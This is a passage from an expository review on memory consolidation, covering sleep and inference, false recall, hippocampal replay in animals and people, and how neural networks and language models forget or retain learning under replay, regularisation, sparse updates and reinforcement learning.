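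Ellenbogen and colleagues tested 56 people in *Human relational memory requires time and sleep* (2007). After 20 minutes, participants chose correctly 52 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. After 12 or 24 hours, the figure was above 75 per cent. Most of this gain came from the passage of time, since 12 hours awake also produced it. Sleep improved performance further only on the most distant pair, B and E, where sleepers scored 93 per cent and people who had stayed awake scored 69 per cent. The sleepers were no more confident in these judgements, which suggests they did not know they had learned anything.

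All the groups remembered more than 85 per cent of the original pairs, and their scores were nearly equal. This counts against the idea that the delay only strengthened the separate memories and that people then combined them at the test. It does not rule the idea out, because scores that high leave little room for a difference between groups to show.

Later experiments have found smaller effects. Foldes, Santamaria and Lewis (2023), in *Sleep-related benefits to transitive inference are modulated by encoding strength*, compared 36 people who slept between sessions with 36 who did not. The sleepers got 62 per cent of the inferences right and the others got 53 per cent, but the difference between the groups was not significant. Foldes and colleagues take the results as evidence of a benefit from sleep because only the sleepers did significantly better than guessing.

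A benefit did appear among people who had learned the original pairs well. For someone who had scored 80 per cent on those pairs before the break, the odds of a correct inference were about 2.4 times higher after sleep than after staying awake. At 60 per cent, there was no reliable difference. This makes sense because people must learn two facts before they can combine them, but the sample was too small to establish that the benefit depends on how well people had learned the pairs.

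Foldes and colleagues again found that sleep helped more with distant pairs, but they report that others have had trouble repeating this result. The amended figures from one earlier replication are just short of statistical significance. Three other studies found that people could draw inferences after a delay but showed no growing advantage for distant pairs.

### False recall of a theme word

Spens and Burgess's extended model falsely recalled related words, as people do in the Deese–Roediger–McDermott task. Participants might study "nurse", "sick", "lawyer", "medicine", "health", "hospital", "dentist" and "physician". When later asked to write down the words they saw, some include "doctor". They can reasonably infer from the list that its theme was medicine, and that inference is derived knowledge. Their error is to treat a word that fits the theme as one that was on the list. An agent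 would make a similar mistake if it logged one of its inferences as something a user had said.

If sleep extracts the general meaning of what people have learned, it might also make false recall more common. Several early experiments found that it did, including one in *Interaction of Sleep and Emotional Content on the Production of False Memories* (McKeon, Pace-Schott and Spencer, 2012). *Sleep smart* (Feld and Diekelmann, 2015) cites two others as evidence that sleep reorganises memory. But some experiments found no effect, and a few found less false recall after sleep.

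Newbury and Monaghan (2018) pooled these experiments in *When does sleep affect veridical and false memory consolidation?* and found no overall effect of sleep on true or false memories. Sleep did seem to increase false memories in experiments with short lists. The typical experiment had about 28 people in each group, but Mak, O'Hagan and colleagues (2023) point out that detecting even a medium-sized effect would require at least 65.

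Mak and colleagues therefore ran a much larger experiment, *A registered report testing the effect of sleep on Deese-Roediger-McDermott false memory*, with 488 people and 20 lists of eight words. After 12 hours, people who had slept recalled an average of 17.3 of the 160 studied words, and those who had stayed awake recalled 13.4. Sleepers also produced slightly more of the 20 theme words, 2.73 against 2.51, but this difference was significant only after adjusting for the number of unrelated wrong words each person wrote down.

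In a later correction to their paper, Mak and colleagues report that the effect of sleep on false recall is no longer significant in their updated analysis, and that the data do not support a reliable effect. They still find that sleep benefits memory for the words people actually studied.

Nagel, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Sleep links gist abstraction to veridical memory*, found neither effect in a preregistered replication of one of the early positive experiments, with 104 people who slept, 101 who stayed awake and 193 in control groups. The original experiment had found more false memories after sleep in people whose memory was poor, whereas the replication found more in people whose memory was good. Nagel and colleagues interpret this as a sign that generalisation during sleep both supports true memories and creates false ones. That would fit the models of consolidation, but it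 remains a hypothesis to test because the two experiments had different results about who is affected.

The timing of tests may explain some of the disagreement. In *Sleep and False Memory Production*, Conte, Malloggi and colleagues (2025) tested 40 people on some lists immediately and on others only after 12 hours. Sleep increased false recall for the lists tested only after the delay and reduced it for the lists tested immediately. The recall group had only 20 people, so this finding also needs repeating.

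The error itself does not depend on sleep. In Mak and colleagues' original figures, people tested straight after studying the lists produced an average of about 2.5 false theme words and 22.8 studied words. People tested 12 hours later produced about 2.6 false theme words but only 15.4 studied words. Much of the distortion was therefore present from the start. It rose from one false theme word for every nine studied words to one for every six, mainly because people had forgotten about a third of the studied words.

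## Brain recordings and lesions

Tests of recall can show that a memory has changed, but not what happened in the brain in the meantime. To study this, neuroscientists examine which memories survive damage to the hippocampus and record brain activity while an animal or a person rests. The recordings matter most for Mumuni and Mumuni's claim because they can reveal whether a resting brain only repeats experience or also recombines it in ways that never happened.

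### What hippocampal damage removes and what it spares

In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain, along with neighbouring tissue, to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could hold a conversation and had normal intelligence, but he forgot new people and events within minutes. He could still learn some skills. With practice he got better at tracing a star that he saw only in a mirror, though he did not remember practising.

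Hippocampal damage also affects abilities that do not look like memory. Bakermans, Warren and colleagues (2025) point out in *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* that patients have trouble navigating, recognising scenes and imagining future or fictitious ones. The patients can still make sentences out of words and combine learned movements.

Many patients also lose memories from before the damage, most often recent ones. Teng and Squire tested a patient, E.P., who could describe the layout of the area where he grew up but never learned his way around the neighbourhood he moved to after he became amnesic.

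In animals, researchers can choose when the damage occurs. *Memory consolidation from seconds to weeks* reproduces data from two such studies of rats, including one by Kim and Fanselow, who gave rats electric shocks in a chamber and later measured how much they froze when they returned to it. Rats that lost the hippocampus a day after training hardly froze, while those that lost it four weeks after training still did. *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* simulates work by Remondes and Schuman, who cut only a pathway from the cortex into the hippocampus. Rats forgot the location they had learned if the cut came soon after learning, but not if it came three weeks later.

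The usual interpretation is that a memory depends on the hippocampus at first and on the neocortex later, as complementary learning systems theory proposes. Signs of activity in the neocortex partly support this. *Retrosplenial cortex in spatial memory* reports that two proteins that mark active neurons were more abundant in one cortical area when rats recalled older memories, but a third marker did not follow this pattern.

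According to multiple trace theory, a rival interpretation, detailed memories of events always need the hippocampus, and only a more general version becomes independent of it. Corkin and colleagues later found that Molaison knew general facts about his childhood but could describe almost no specific events from it. But Squire's group reported that other patients recalled events from early life in as much detail as healthy people. The findings may differ because some patients have more damage outside the hippocampus than others.

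Experiments on fear in rats cannot show whether consolidation preserves only a general version of an episode, turning it into semantic memory, or preserves the whole episode and mainly changes where the brain keeps it. A rat may freeze in a chamber because it remembers the shock, or because it knows only that this sort of place is dangerous.

### How prior knowledge speeds consolidation

In *Schemas and memory consolidation*, Tse, Langston and colleagues (2007) describe the rat experiments that led to the revision of complementary learning systems theory. They trained rats in an arena with six sand wells, each holding food of a different flavour. At the start of a trial, a rat tasted one flavour, such as banana, and had to find the well with more of it. Each flavour stayed in the same well, and the rats learned the arrangement over about a month. Rats without a working hippocampus never learned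 it.

The researchers then replaced two of the flavours and their places with new ones, and gave the rats a single trial with each new pair. The next day, the rats dug mainly in the correct places. A day later, the researchers destroyed the hippocampus in ten of the rats. After recovering, these rats remembered the new pairs as well as the comparison rats did. They could not learn two further pairs, so they probably had not relearned the earlier ones after the operation. In a separate group, damage three hours after the single trial eliminated memory for the new pairs, whereas damage after 48 hours did not.

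Practice at the task does not explain the speed. When the same rats moved to another room with new flavours and places, they learned no faster than they had at first. Tse and colleagues also trained nine rats in two rooms over the same period. In one room the flavours kept their places, and in the other they changed places every two sessions. The rats then had one trial with each of several new pairs, and a day later they remembered only those from the consistent room. Familiarity with a room is therefore not enough for fast learning. This comparison is weaker evidence for a schema, though, because the rats may have learned that pairings in the other room do not last.

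*Spacing Repetitions Over Long Timescales* describes a follow-up study that examined the neocortex directly. Genes involved in changing connections between neurons were more active there when rats learned new pairs in a familiar arena than in a new one.

The schema did not contain the location of a new flavour, so the rats needed new evidence from a trial and a hippocampus to learn from it. Their prior knowledge changed how soon the memory stopped depending on the hippocampus.

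### How researchers detect replay

Many neurons in the hippocampus are place cells, which fire mainly when an animal is in a particular location. Researchers record many of these cells at once while a rat explores a maze, then draw a rate map for each cell, showing its firing rate at every location. When the rat later rests or sleeps, its hippocampus produces sharp-wave ripples, bursts of fast electrical activity that last 30 to 100 milliseconds.

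Suppose three of a rat's cells fire at the beginning, middle and end of a corridor. If they fire in the same order during a ripple, while the rat sits still, researchers count this as replay. *Accounting for multiscale processing in adaptive real-world decision-making via the hippocampus* distinguishes replay from reactivation, in which cells that were active together are active together again, in no particular order. To find longer sequences, researchers divide the ripple into short time windows and use the rate maps to estimate which location the firing in each window most likely represents. They then check whether the locations form a path more often than they would by chance.

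### Sequences that never happened

Replay can repeat a journey forwards or backwards, but it can also depart from what the animal experienced. *Reasoning with programs in replay* (Veselic, Mohsen and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which animals explored two adjoining sections of a maze separately, and replay later ran through both as one continuous path. Other researchers, using a T-shaped maze, recorded replay sequences that went straight from one arm into the other, a shortcut the rats had never taken.

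If the sections really connect, the joined path is a conclusion that the animal's experience supports, so it may be derived knowledge. But the recording does not show that the animal knows about the path or could use it.

In *Human Replay Spontaneously Reorganizes Experience*, Liu, Dolan and colleagues (2019) looked for similar reordering in people using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head. On the first day, participants learned a rule for putting scrambled pictures in order. On the second, they applied the rule to eight new pictures, which formed two sequences of four. For example, they saw C followed by D, then A followed by B, then B followed by C, from which they could infer the order A, B, C, D.

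The researchers had trained classifiers to recognise the MEG pattern that each picture evoked. They applied these to recordings from five minutes of rest and tested whether the patterns tended to occur in a consistent order. Among 21 participants, the patterns followed the inferred order, about 40 milliseconds apart. There was no evidence that they followed the order in which the pictures had appeared.

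Because participants had seen A with B, B with C and C with D, a chain of simple associations could have produced this result. Liu and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, with 22 usable recordings, in which no two neighbours in the true order appeared one after the other. Replay again followed the inferred order. They also found patterns that represented a position in the sequence, whichever picture was there. These came about 50 milliseconds before the pattern for the picture itself. Position patterns also occurred in reverse order before participants had seen the new pictures, which suggests their brains were reusing a structure from the day before.

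Participants had worked out the true order while awake, and replay reflected the result. The researchers had explained the rule and quizzed them on the order before the rest period began. In the experiment that kept neighbouring pairs together, participants already answered 94 per cent of these questions correctly. Participants with stronger replay did not perform better, though Liu and colleagues point out that nearly everyone knew the sequences well, which left little room for a difference.

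Veselic and colleagues did find a link between replay and performance. Their participants had up to 20 seconds to work through new sequences of operations in their heads. Their brains replayed the steps of the correct sequence about 80 milliseconds apart, but only on trials where they later answered correctly. The replay happened while they were reasoning about a problem on a screen, so it is not evidence about consolidation.

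Electrodes inside the brain measure neural activity more directly than MEG. In *Human hippocampal and entorhinal neurons encode the temporal structure of experience*, Tacikowski, Kalender and colleagues (2024) recorded from 17 people with epilepsy who had electrodes implanted for medical reasons. The participants saw six pictures in an order that followed a hidden pattern. Neurons that had responded most to one picture gradually began to respond to the pictures that could come next to it in the order, although no participant reported noticing the pattern. The study also found replay, but only of paths that participants had already seen, so it does not confirm Liu and colleagues' finding about inferred order.

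### Replay as a way to build a map

Bakermans and colleagues propose that an animal uses replay to work out what a discovery means for places other than its current location. In their model, the hippocampus composes a memory of each environment from building blocks the brain already has, rather than learning the environment from scratch.

Some of these come from the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus. Grid cells there encode location. Object-vector cells fire at a fixed distance and direction from an object, such as 30 centimetres to its south, whatever room the object is in. Other cells do the same for walls and rewards. A cell in the model's hippocampus combines two codes by firing only where a particular grid cell and a particular vector cell are both active. Five grid cells and four vector cells give 20 such combinations.

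A memory of this kind implies an action. If the code stored at a location means food is to the east, the animal should go east. Bakermans and colleagues trained simulated agents to choose the best step towards a reward. One agent knew only its location, and another knew its distance and direction from the walls and the reward. Both did well in their training environment. When the walls and the reward were in new places and neither agent was trained further, only the second agent still found its way.

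For this to work, the right memory has to be available at every location. A rat that finds food knows where the food is while standing beside it, but three steps to the south it needs a memory that means "food three steps north". In the model, replay creates these memories without the rat having to walk to each location. Starting from the food, replay follows an imagined path, updates the rat's location and the direction of the food at each step, and stores the two together.

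In the simulations, one imagined visit to each location was enough, whatever the route. A standard method from reinforcement learning, which passes information about reward from each location to its neighbours, needed many more visits when the routes were random. The model's updates are slightly inaccurate, and the errors add up along a path. But errors from separate replays tend to cancel out, so repetition makes the stored memory more accurate. It only removes errors that the updates introduced, without adding evidence about the world.

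The model predicts that some cells will fire for a distant location in replay before they fire there during a real visit. Bakermans' team published this prediction before testing it on other researchers' recordings. In one set of recordings, rats alternated between a fixed "home" well and other wells they had to search for. Whenever a cell fired during replay, the team used the other cells to estimate the replayed location, then compared the cell's rate map before and after that replay.

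After replays at the home well, a cell's firing increased on average at the location where it had fired in the replay. Replays elsewhere had no such effect. The increase remained when the researchers considered only locations more than 50 centimetres from home.

The home well moved on the second day. A cell that responds to the area south-east of home should begin to fire south-east of the new well and stop firing south-east of the old one. The researchers could not follow cells between days, so they looked for this pattern within the second day. They found a tendency towards it across 651 cells. The cells that showed it most clearly also fired more often in replay, and at the locations where their rate maps changed.

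The other recordings came from a maze of four rooms in which some doors locked halfway through the experiment. Cells that fired outside their usual locations while an animal sat at a locked door were more likely to develop new firing locations. The researchers could not decode replay from these recordings and used the unusual firing as a substitute, so they call this result suggestive.

If the model is right, replay produces derived knowledge. For example, a locked door can change the best route from a distant room, and the animal can work out the new route from its existing map. But the recordings do not establish that replay causes cells to acquire new firing locations. A cell that is acquiring one for some other reason might fire there in replay and again on the next visit. The model also relies on environments made of familiar parts, and Bakermans and colleagues suggest that a slower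 form of learning may handle other environments.

### Whether ordinary recall could explain the new sequences

Zhou, Kahana and Schapiro (2026), in *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation*, offer a simpler explanation for many of the ways replay departs from experience. Their model links each experience to a context, a fading mixture of that experience and the ones before it. During rest, the model reactivates one item, which brings back its context. That context makes other items experienced around the same time more likely to come next, and the process repeats until the sequence ends.

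This can produce a shortcut through a T-shaped maze. Journeys into both arms pass through the junction, so reactivating it brings back a context that the two journeys share, and the replayed sequence can cross from one arm to the other. Such shortcuts occurred in about 0.5 per cent of the model's replays and are also rare in rats.

The model also favours the inferred order in Liu and colleagues' experiment with intact pairs. The two pictures in a pair appeared 300 milliseconds apart, with 900 milliseconds between pairs, so the context changed less within a pair than between pairs. Overlapping pairs then linked into the full sequence. This explanation does not directly apply to the experiment in which true neighbours never appeared together. But participants in that experiment had to think of the true order during the quizzes, which may have linked the pictures much as seeing them in that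 order would have. Measuring replay before asking anyone for the order would help settle whether the quizzes had this effect.

The effect of moving the home well is harder to explain with Zhou and colleagues' model. The model has no code for distance and direction from a landmark, so it does not explain why a cell's firing location would move with the landmark.

Recall of this simple kind can still produce useful conclusions. Zhou and colleagues simulated an experiment with six sequences, which led from three starting pictures to two end pictures. The model learned that reaching one end picture from one of the starting pictures brought a reward. After a rest, but not before, it also preferred the sequences that led to the same end picture from the other starting pictures. It had never received a reward on those sequences and did not calculate their value. The reward had strengthened one memory,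 and rest reactivated others connected with it.

In *The hippocampus as a generative model*, Nalluru, Glitz and colleagues (2026) compare how replay trains the rest of the brain to a method for training neural networks. In this method, a network generates an example from a known cause, such as a banana, and then learns to recognise the cause from the example. The network always has the right answer, but its examples reflect its own model of the world, so practising on them cannot reveal that the model is wrong.

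### Disrupting and prolonging replay

To find out whether replay improves memory, researchers have to interfere with it. They can detect a ripple as it begins and cut it short with a brief electrical pulse. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* describes an experiment in which rats learned where to find food in an eight-arm maze. Rats whose ripples were disrupted during sleep after training learned more slowly and performed consistently worse than rats that received pulses outside ripples, so the pulses themselves were not the cause.

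*Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations* (Deceuninck and Kloosterman, 2024) cites earlier findings that lengthening rats' waking ripples made them learn to alternate between parts of a maze faster, while disrupting the ripples slowed this learning.

Deceuninck and Kloosterman's experiments suggest that waking ripples matter little for memories needed for only minutes. In one task, five trained rats visited four arms of a maze and soon afterwards had to find the other four. They completed 68 per cent of trials without an error when pulses disrupted their ripples, 73 per cent when the pulses came slightly too late to do so, and 72 per cent with no pulses, but these differences were not significant. In another task, rats learned a new set of four rewarded arms each day, equally fast with and without disruption. Deceuninck and Kloosterman think that the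 effect of waking replay builds up over hours or longer.

Memories of new experiences seem to depend on ripples more than memories of familiar ones do. In *Hippocampal Offline Reactivation Consolidates Recently Formed Cell Assembly Patterns during Sharp Wave-Ripples*, van de Ven, Trouche and colleagues (2016) identified groups of neurons that fired together while mice explored. Disrupting ripples impaired the later return of groups that represented a new place, but not of groups that represented a familiar one.

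Bhattarai and Dragoi (2026), in *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema*, combined disruption with a schema task similar to Tse and colleagues'. Over six to eight weeks, rats learned which arm of a maze led to each of six flavours. The researchers then replaced three of the flavours, and on another day all six. In the first session after a change, the rats performed at about chance on the new flavours, but they did much better after a period of rest and sleep. They needed about one session to learn the new pairs, compared with 16 for the original ones.

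The rats had already improved in the first block of trials after the break. Each block tested each flavour once, so they had no new practice with a flavour before being tested on it. This avoids a problem with the human experiments on insight, in which participants usually discovered the rule only after many more trials. When Bhattarai and Dragoi disrupted ripples during the break, the fast learning did not occur. The rats had encountered the new pairs before the break, so rest helped them use what they had already stored.

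Experiments that cut ripples short provide good evidence that activity during ripples helps memory. They do not show that sequences the animal never experienced contribute, because cutting a ripple short stops any sequence under way, whether it repeats a real journey or joins two separate ones. To test whether the new sequences contribute, researchers would have to detect them as they began and interrupt only those. If the animals then remembered the paths they had travelled but could no longer find the shortcut between them, the new sequences would have been helping them find it.

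## Experiments on forgetting and retention in neural networks

Experimenters can choose what an artificial neural network reviews and read every weight before and after, whereas nobody can yet choose which sequences a rat's brain replays. Researchers have used this control mainly to study catastrophic forgetting, which McCloskey and Cohen first demonstrated in 1989 and called catastrophic interference. There is now good evidence about how a network can keep what it has learned, but much less about whether reviewing old experience makes it perform better than it did before.

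### How a second task erases the first

The network that trained only on penguins got worse at canaries because both relied on the same bird weight. Whether such interference leads to wrong answers depends on how much the tasks overlap. Suppose a network has two outputs, A and B. Each output adds up its weights from the lit pixels, and the network names the image whose output is larger. All weights start at zero. Image A lights four pixels, and image B lights three of those and one other.

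In task A, the network receives only image A and must produce 1 on output A and 0 on output B. Gradient descent raises the weights from the four lit pixels to output A equally, to 0.25 each. Output A is then 1, and accuracy on the task is 100 per cent.

In task B, the network receives only image B and must produce 0 on output A and 1 on output B. At first, the three shared pixels give output A a value of 0.75. Training removes this error by lowering the weights from all four lit pixels to output A by 0.1875 each, which leaves the weights from the shared pixels at 0.0625. The weights from the same four pixels to output B rise to 0.25.

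When the network is shown image A again, output A is 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625, or about 0.44, and output B is 3 × 0.25, or 0.75. Output B is larger, so the network classifies the image as B, and its accuracy on task A has dropped from 100 per cent to zero. If the images had shared only two pixels, output A would have been 0.75 and output B 0.5, and the network would still have been right.

Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks*, found a similar threshold in a network that learned four 100-pixel images, two at a time. The network learned the second pair without losing the first when the overlap was fewer than 12 pixels, but assigned every image to the second pair when the overlap was larger.

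The old task does not vanish completely. In the example, the weight from the pixel that only image A uses is still 0.25.

### Early remedies

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017, restrains the weights that an earlier task relies on. After task A, the network trains on task B with the loss

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2.$$

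Here $\theta$ is the full set of weights, $\theta_i$ is one of them, and $L_B(\theta)$ is the ordinary error on task B. $\theta^*_{A,i}$ is the value of $\theta_i$ at the end of task A. The Fisher information $F_i$ measures how strongly the network's predictions on task A respond to a small change in $\theta_i$. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much task A counts relative to task B.

Suppose a network has two weights, both equal to 1 after task A, with $F_1 = 1$ and $F_2 = 0.125$. Task B requires them to add up to 4, so let $L_B = \frac{1}{2}(\theta_1 + \theta_2 - 4)^2$. Ordinary training moves both to 2. With $\lambda = 1$, EWC moves the first weight, which matters more for task A, only to 1.2 and the second to 2.6. They add up to 3.8, so the network learns task B slightly less well. But the penalty term, which estimates the damage to task A, is 0.18, compared with 0.56 after ordinary training.

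Another early remedy is replay. Rehearsal replays stored examples, while generative replay trains a network to produce similar ones, which avoids storing the originals. *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* (van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias, 2020) reports that generative replay prevents forgetting on toy problems, even when a network must tell apart categories it learned at different times.

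Tadros and colleagues' method, sleep replay consolidation, feeds the network random patterns after each task instead of examples of either sort. Each pixel in these patterns is lit about as often as it was, on average, in all the training so far. The network's units either fire or stay silent. The connection between two units gets stronger if the sending unit fires and the receiving unit then fires too, and weaker if the receiving unit fires while the sending unit is silent.

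In the four-image network, this made the pixels unique to the first pair inhibit the outputs for the second pair. The network could then recognise the first pair again at levels of overlap where training had erased it. The network saw no old images during this phase, so the recovered information must have been in its weights, apart from the little that the average brightness of the pixels could supply.

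Tadros and colleagues also compared methods on standard image datasets. In two of the tests, a network learned ten categories of either handwritten digits or small photographs, two at a time, and then had to choose among all ten. In another, it learned digits and then pictures of clothing. Average accuracy, in per cent, was as follows.

| Method | Digits in pairs | Photographs in pairs | Digits, then clothing |
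|---|---|---|---|
| One task after another, no protection | 19 | 19 | 47 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 20 | 19 | 75 |
| Orthogonal weight modification | 77 | 34 | 91 |
| Sleep-like replay | 48 | 45 | 61 |
| Rehearsal with 0.75% of old data | 80 | 39 | 83 |
| Rehearsal and sleep-like replay | 86 | 58 | 83 |
| All tasks at once | 98 | 72 | 90 |

EWC helped with two separate datasets but hardly at all when the network had to compare categories from different tasks. Its penalty on weight changes gives the network no practice at such comparisons. Orthogonal weight modification, a newer method that also constrains weight changes, did much better, so the weakness is not common to all such methods. Storing less than 1% of the old examples also recovered most of the lost accuracy on digits.

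Another remedy is to freeze the existing weights and train a small added module for each new task. This prevents interference between tasks as long as the modules stay separate. However, the model grows with every task, it needs a way to choose the right module, and what it learns for one task cannot help with another. Small modules also have limited capacity. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) make this objection to LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular method that trains small matrices alongside a language model's frozen weights.

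### Losing the ability to learn

A network may stop learning new tasks even if it forgets nothing. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring them to tell apart two kinds of picture, such as cats and houses. Accuracy declined even though the tasks did not get harder. The researchers tested the networks on each task straight after training on it, so forgetting could not affect the score. An earlier version of the work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023), reports accuracy of 89 per cent on an early task and 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network.

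In another experiment, a network started with five categories of image and received five more at a time, up to 100, while continuing to train on the old ones. At first its earlier learning helped it do better than a network trained from scratch on the same categories. After 40 categories the advantage began to reverse, and by the end it was 5 per cent less accurate than the network trained from scratch.

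A simulated ant-like robot improved at walking for about 3 million time steps, then declined. After 20 million it failed every time, although its task had never changed. Most of the units in its network had become dormant, and the weights had kept growing.

Dohare and colleagues' main remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a tiny proportion of little-used units to random values at each step. L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, also helped. Its penalty is the EWC penalty with every $F_i$ set to 1 and every old value replaced by zero, so it pulls weights towards zero, whereas EWC pulls them towards their old values. Protecting old knowledge and staying able to learn can therefore require opposite adjustments to the same weight. Dohare and colleagues did not test large language models, because a systematic study would have cost too much.

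### Writing facts into a language model one at a time

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on twenty invented facts, one after another. One was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. In one condition, they presented each fact as the same statement in two formats. In another, they used 24 varied examples of each fact, including rewordings, questions with answers and consequences of the fact.

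After training the model on the twentieth fact, the researchers asked it new questions about the first nineteen. It answered 1 per cent correctly when trained on repeated statements and 46 per cent when trained on varied examples. The original model answered 91 per cent correctly when it had the relevant fact in its context, though the marking was more lenient.

The model's retention of an old fact depended on how the researchers taught later facts, while how they had taught the old fact itself made no clear difference. In a separate test, the model correctly answered 44 to 48 per cent of questions about an old fact when ten later facts were taught with varied examples, but only 8 to 9 per cent when they were taught as repeated statements. This may be due to the size of the weight changes rather than the variety of the examples, because training on one repeated sentence changed the weights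 more.

Here too, forgotten facts left traces. When the model could no longer answer any questions about a fact, the statement of that fact typically kept 69 per cent of its original rise in log-probability. A similar share of the wrong answers contained something from a later fact. This suggests that newer facts were intruding on the answers and had not simply erased the old facts, though O'Neill and colleagues did not show that the old answers could be recovered.

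They also tried training a separate LoRA module for each fact and keeping all the modules active together. Accuracy on the harder questions was 47 per cent with an extra penalty that kept the modules from overlapping and 44 per cent without it, close to the 46 per cent for merging each module into the model. Teaching the model twenty invented facts with varied examples also lowered its accuracy on a short general test from 81 to 62 per cent.

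Models also forget earlier facts when they learn new ones in larger batches. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a model learned four sets of 500 facts through a method that confines all updates to a bounded space in the weights. After learning the other three sets, it kept 31 per cent of its recall of the first.

### Replay and sparse updates in current models

A language model can generate its own replay material, because it has learned to produce text like its training data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, first tried this on a tiny model that learned to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1,000, in that order. With ordinary training, the model lost each skill when it started learning the next. When it generated examples of its earlier tasks and trained on them alongside the new one, it lost none of its earlier skills.

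In a more realistic test, they trained a 205-million-parameter model on general text and then on mathematics. Ordinary fine-tuning learned the mathematics well but forgot the general text, while LoRA learned less of the mathematics and forgot more of the general text. The best method penalised the model for changing its predictions on replayed text. Replaying text the model had written itself worked as well as replaying real training data. They found a similar result with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which they trained to write code for designing computer chips. Given only a start-of-text marker, this model produced passages resembling its original training data.

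Replay did not help a model that had no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained two 6-million-parameter models, one on 20 tokens of text per parameter and the other on 17,000. The lightly trained model could improve in Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained model could improve in one language only by getting worse at the other.

Self-generated replay is a clear example of memory working without new evidence, because the model reviews only what it generates from its own weights. Replay can protect only what the model can still produce, so the model is unlikely to review a fact that an earlier update has made inaccessible.

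Lin and colleagues limit interference by changing very few numbers. Their model has 1.3 billion parameters, and one of its layers looks up information in a pool of a million memory slots. For a new fact, training changes only the slots that the fact uses heavily and other text seldom uses. With $c(i)$ as the number of times the current batch of text uses slot $i$, and $B$ as a set of 1,000 batches of ordinary text, the score of a slot is

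$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log\frac{|B|+1}{b(i)+1},$$

where $b(i)$ is the number of ordinary batches that use the slot. If all 1,000 use it, the logarithm is zero and so is the score, however much the new fact needs it. A slot that receives 2 per cent of the current uses and appears in only nine ordinary batches scores about 0.09. Training then updates the 500 highest-scoring slots.

The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence and measured its score on a separate set of questions. The score dropped by 89 per cent with full fine-tuning, 71 per cent with LoRA and 11 per cent with sparse updates, which learned the new facts at least as well as the other methods. Sparse updates also gave the best combination of learning and retention when the researchers tried a range of settings for each method. The main obstacle is that most existing models have no memory layer,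 although *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) reports minimal forgetting after adding memory layers to trained models.

### Whether reinforcement learning forgets less

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate answers that someone else has supplied. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Several studies in 2025 concluded that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

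Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained a model on seven sets of questions about images, one after another. With supervised fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 95.2 to 76.1 per cent on the first set, ScienceQA, and from 52.1 to 40.1 per cent on MMMU, a general test. With reinforcement learning, the model kept its old skills and its MMMU score rose to 54.2 per cent. But the supervised runs used a learning rate ten times as high, which by itself could cause more forgetting.

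Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on a general knowledge test. Supervised fine-tuning raised the model's score by 11.1 percentage points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5. Reinforcement learning raised the score by 14.6 points without lowering the average on other tasks. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning's use of the model's own current answers. The model also forgot much less under supervised fine-tuning when it generated a new set of answers to train on at the start of each pass through the data.

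Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer an explanation. Many different answers can be right, and reinforcement learning tends to settle on right answers that the model was already inclined to give. They measure how far training has moved the model by

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right],$$

where $x$ is a question from the new task, $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the original model's probability of giving answer $y$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the trained model's.

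In one experiment, a small network saw handwritten digits and had to answer with any even digit if the digit shown was even and any odd digit if it was odd. Reinforcement learning let a network shown a 4 keep answering "4", while supervised training used one arbitrary set of labels, in which the label for a 4 might be "2". The distance between a network's answers before and after training predicted how much it forgot about pictures of clothing, accounting for 96 per cent of the variation. In language models the figure was 71 per cent, and Chen and colleagues found the relationship did not always hold in their experiments.

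Shenfeld and colleagues then worked out which correct labels would change the small network least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so supervised training is not inherently more prone to forgetting. It can still cause forgetting when every supplied answer is correct. According to *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026), a theoretical study, this can happen because training also fits the network to the style of the answers, which may disturb its earlier predictions.

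The gap between the methods now looks smaller. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) repeated several of these comparisons with lower learning rates and smaller batches (fewer examples per weight update). On a task of choosing software tools, gentler supervised training scored about one percentage point lower on the new task but kept nine points more of the old abilities. In Chen and colleagues' general knowledge experiment, supervised training with the right settings matched the gain from reinforcement learning with essentially no loss elsewhere.

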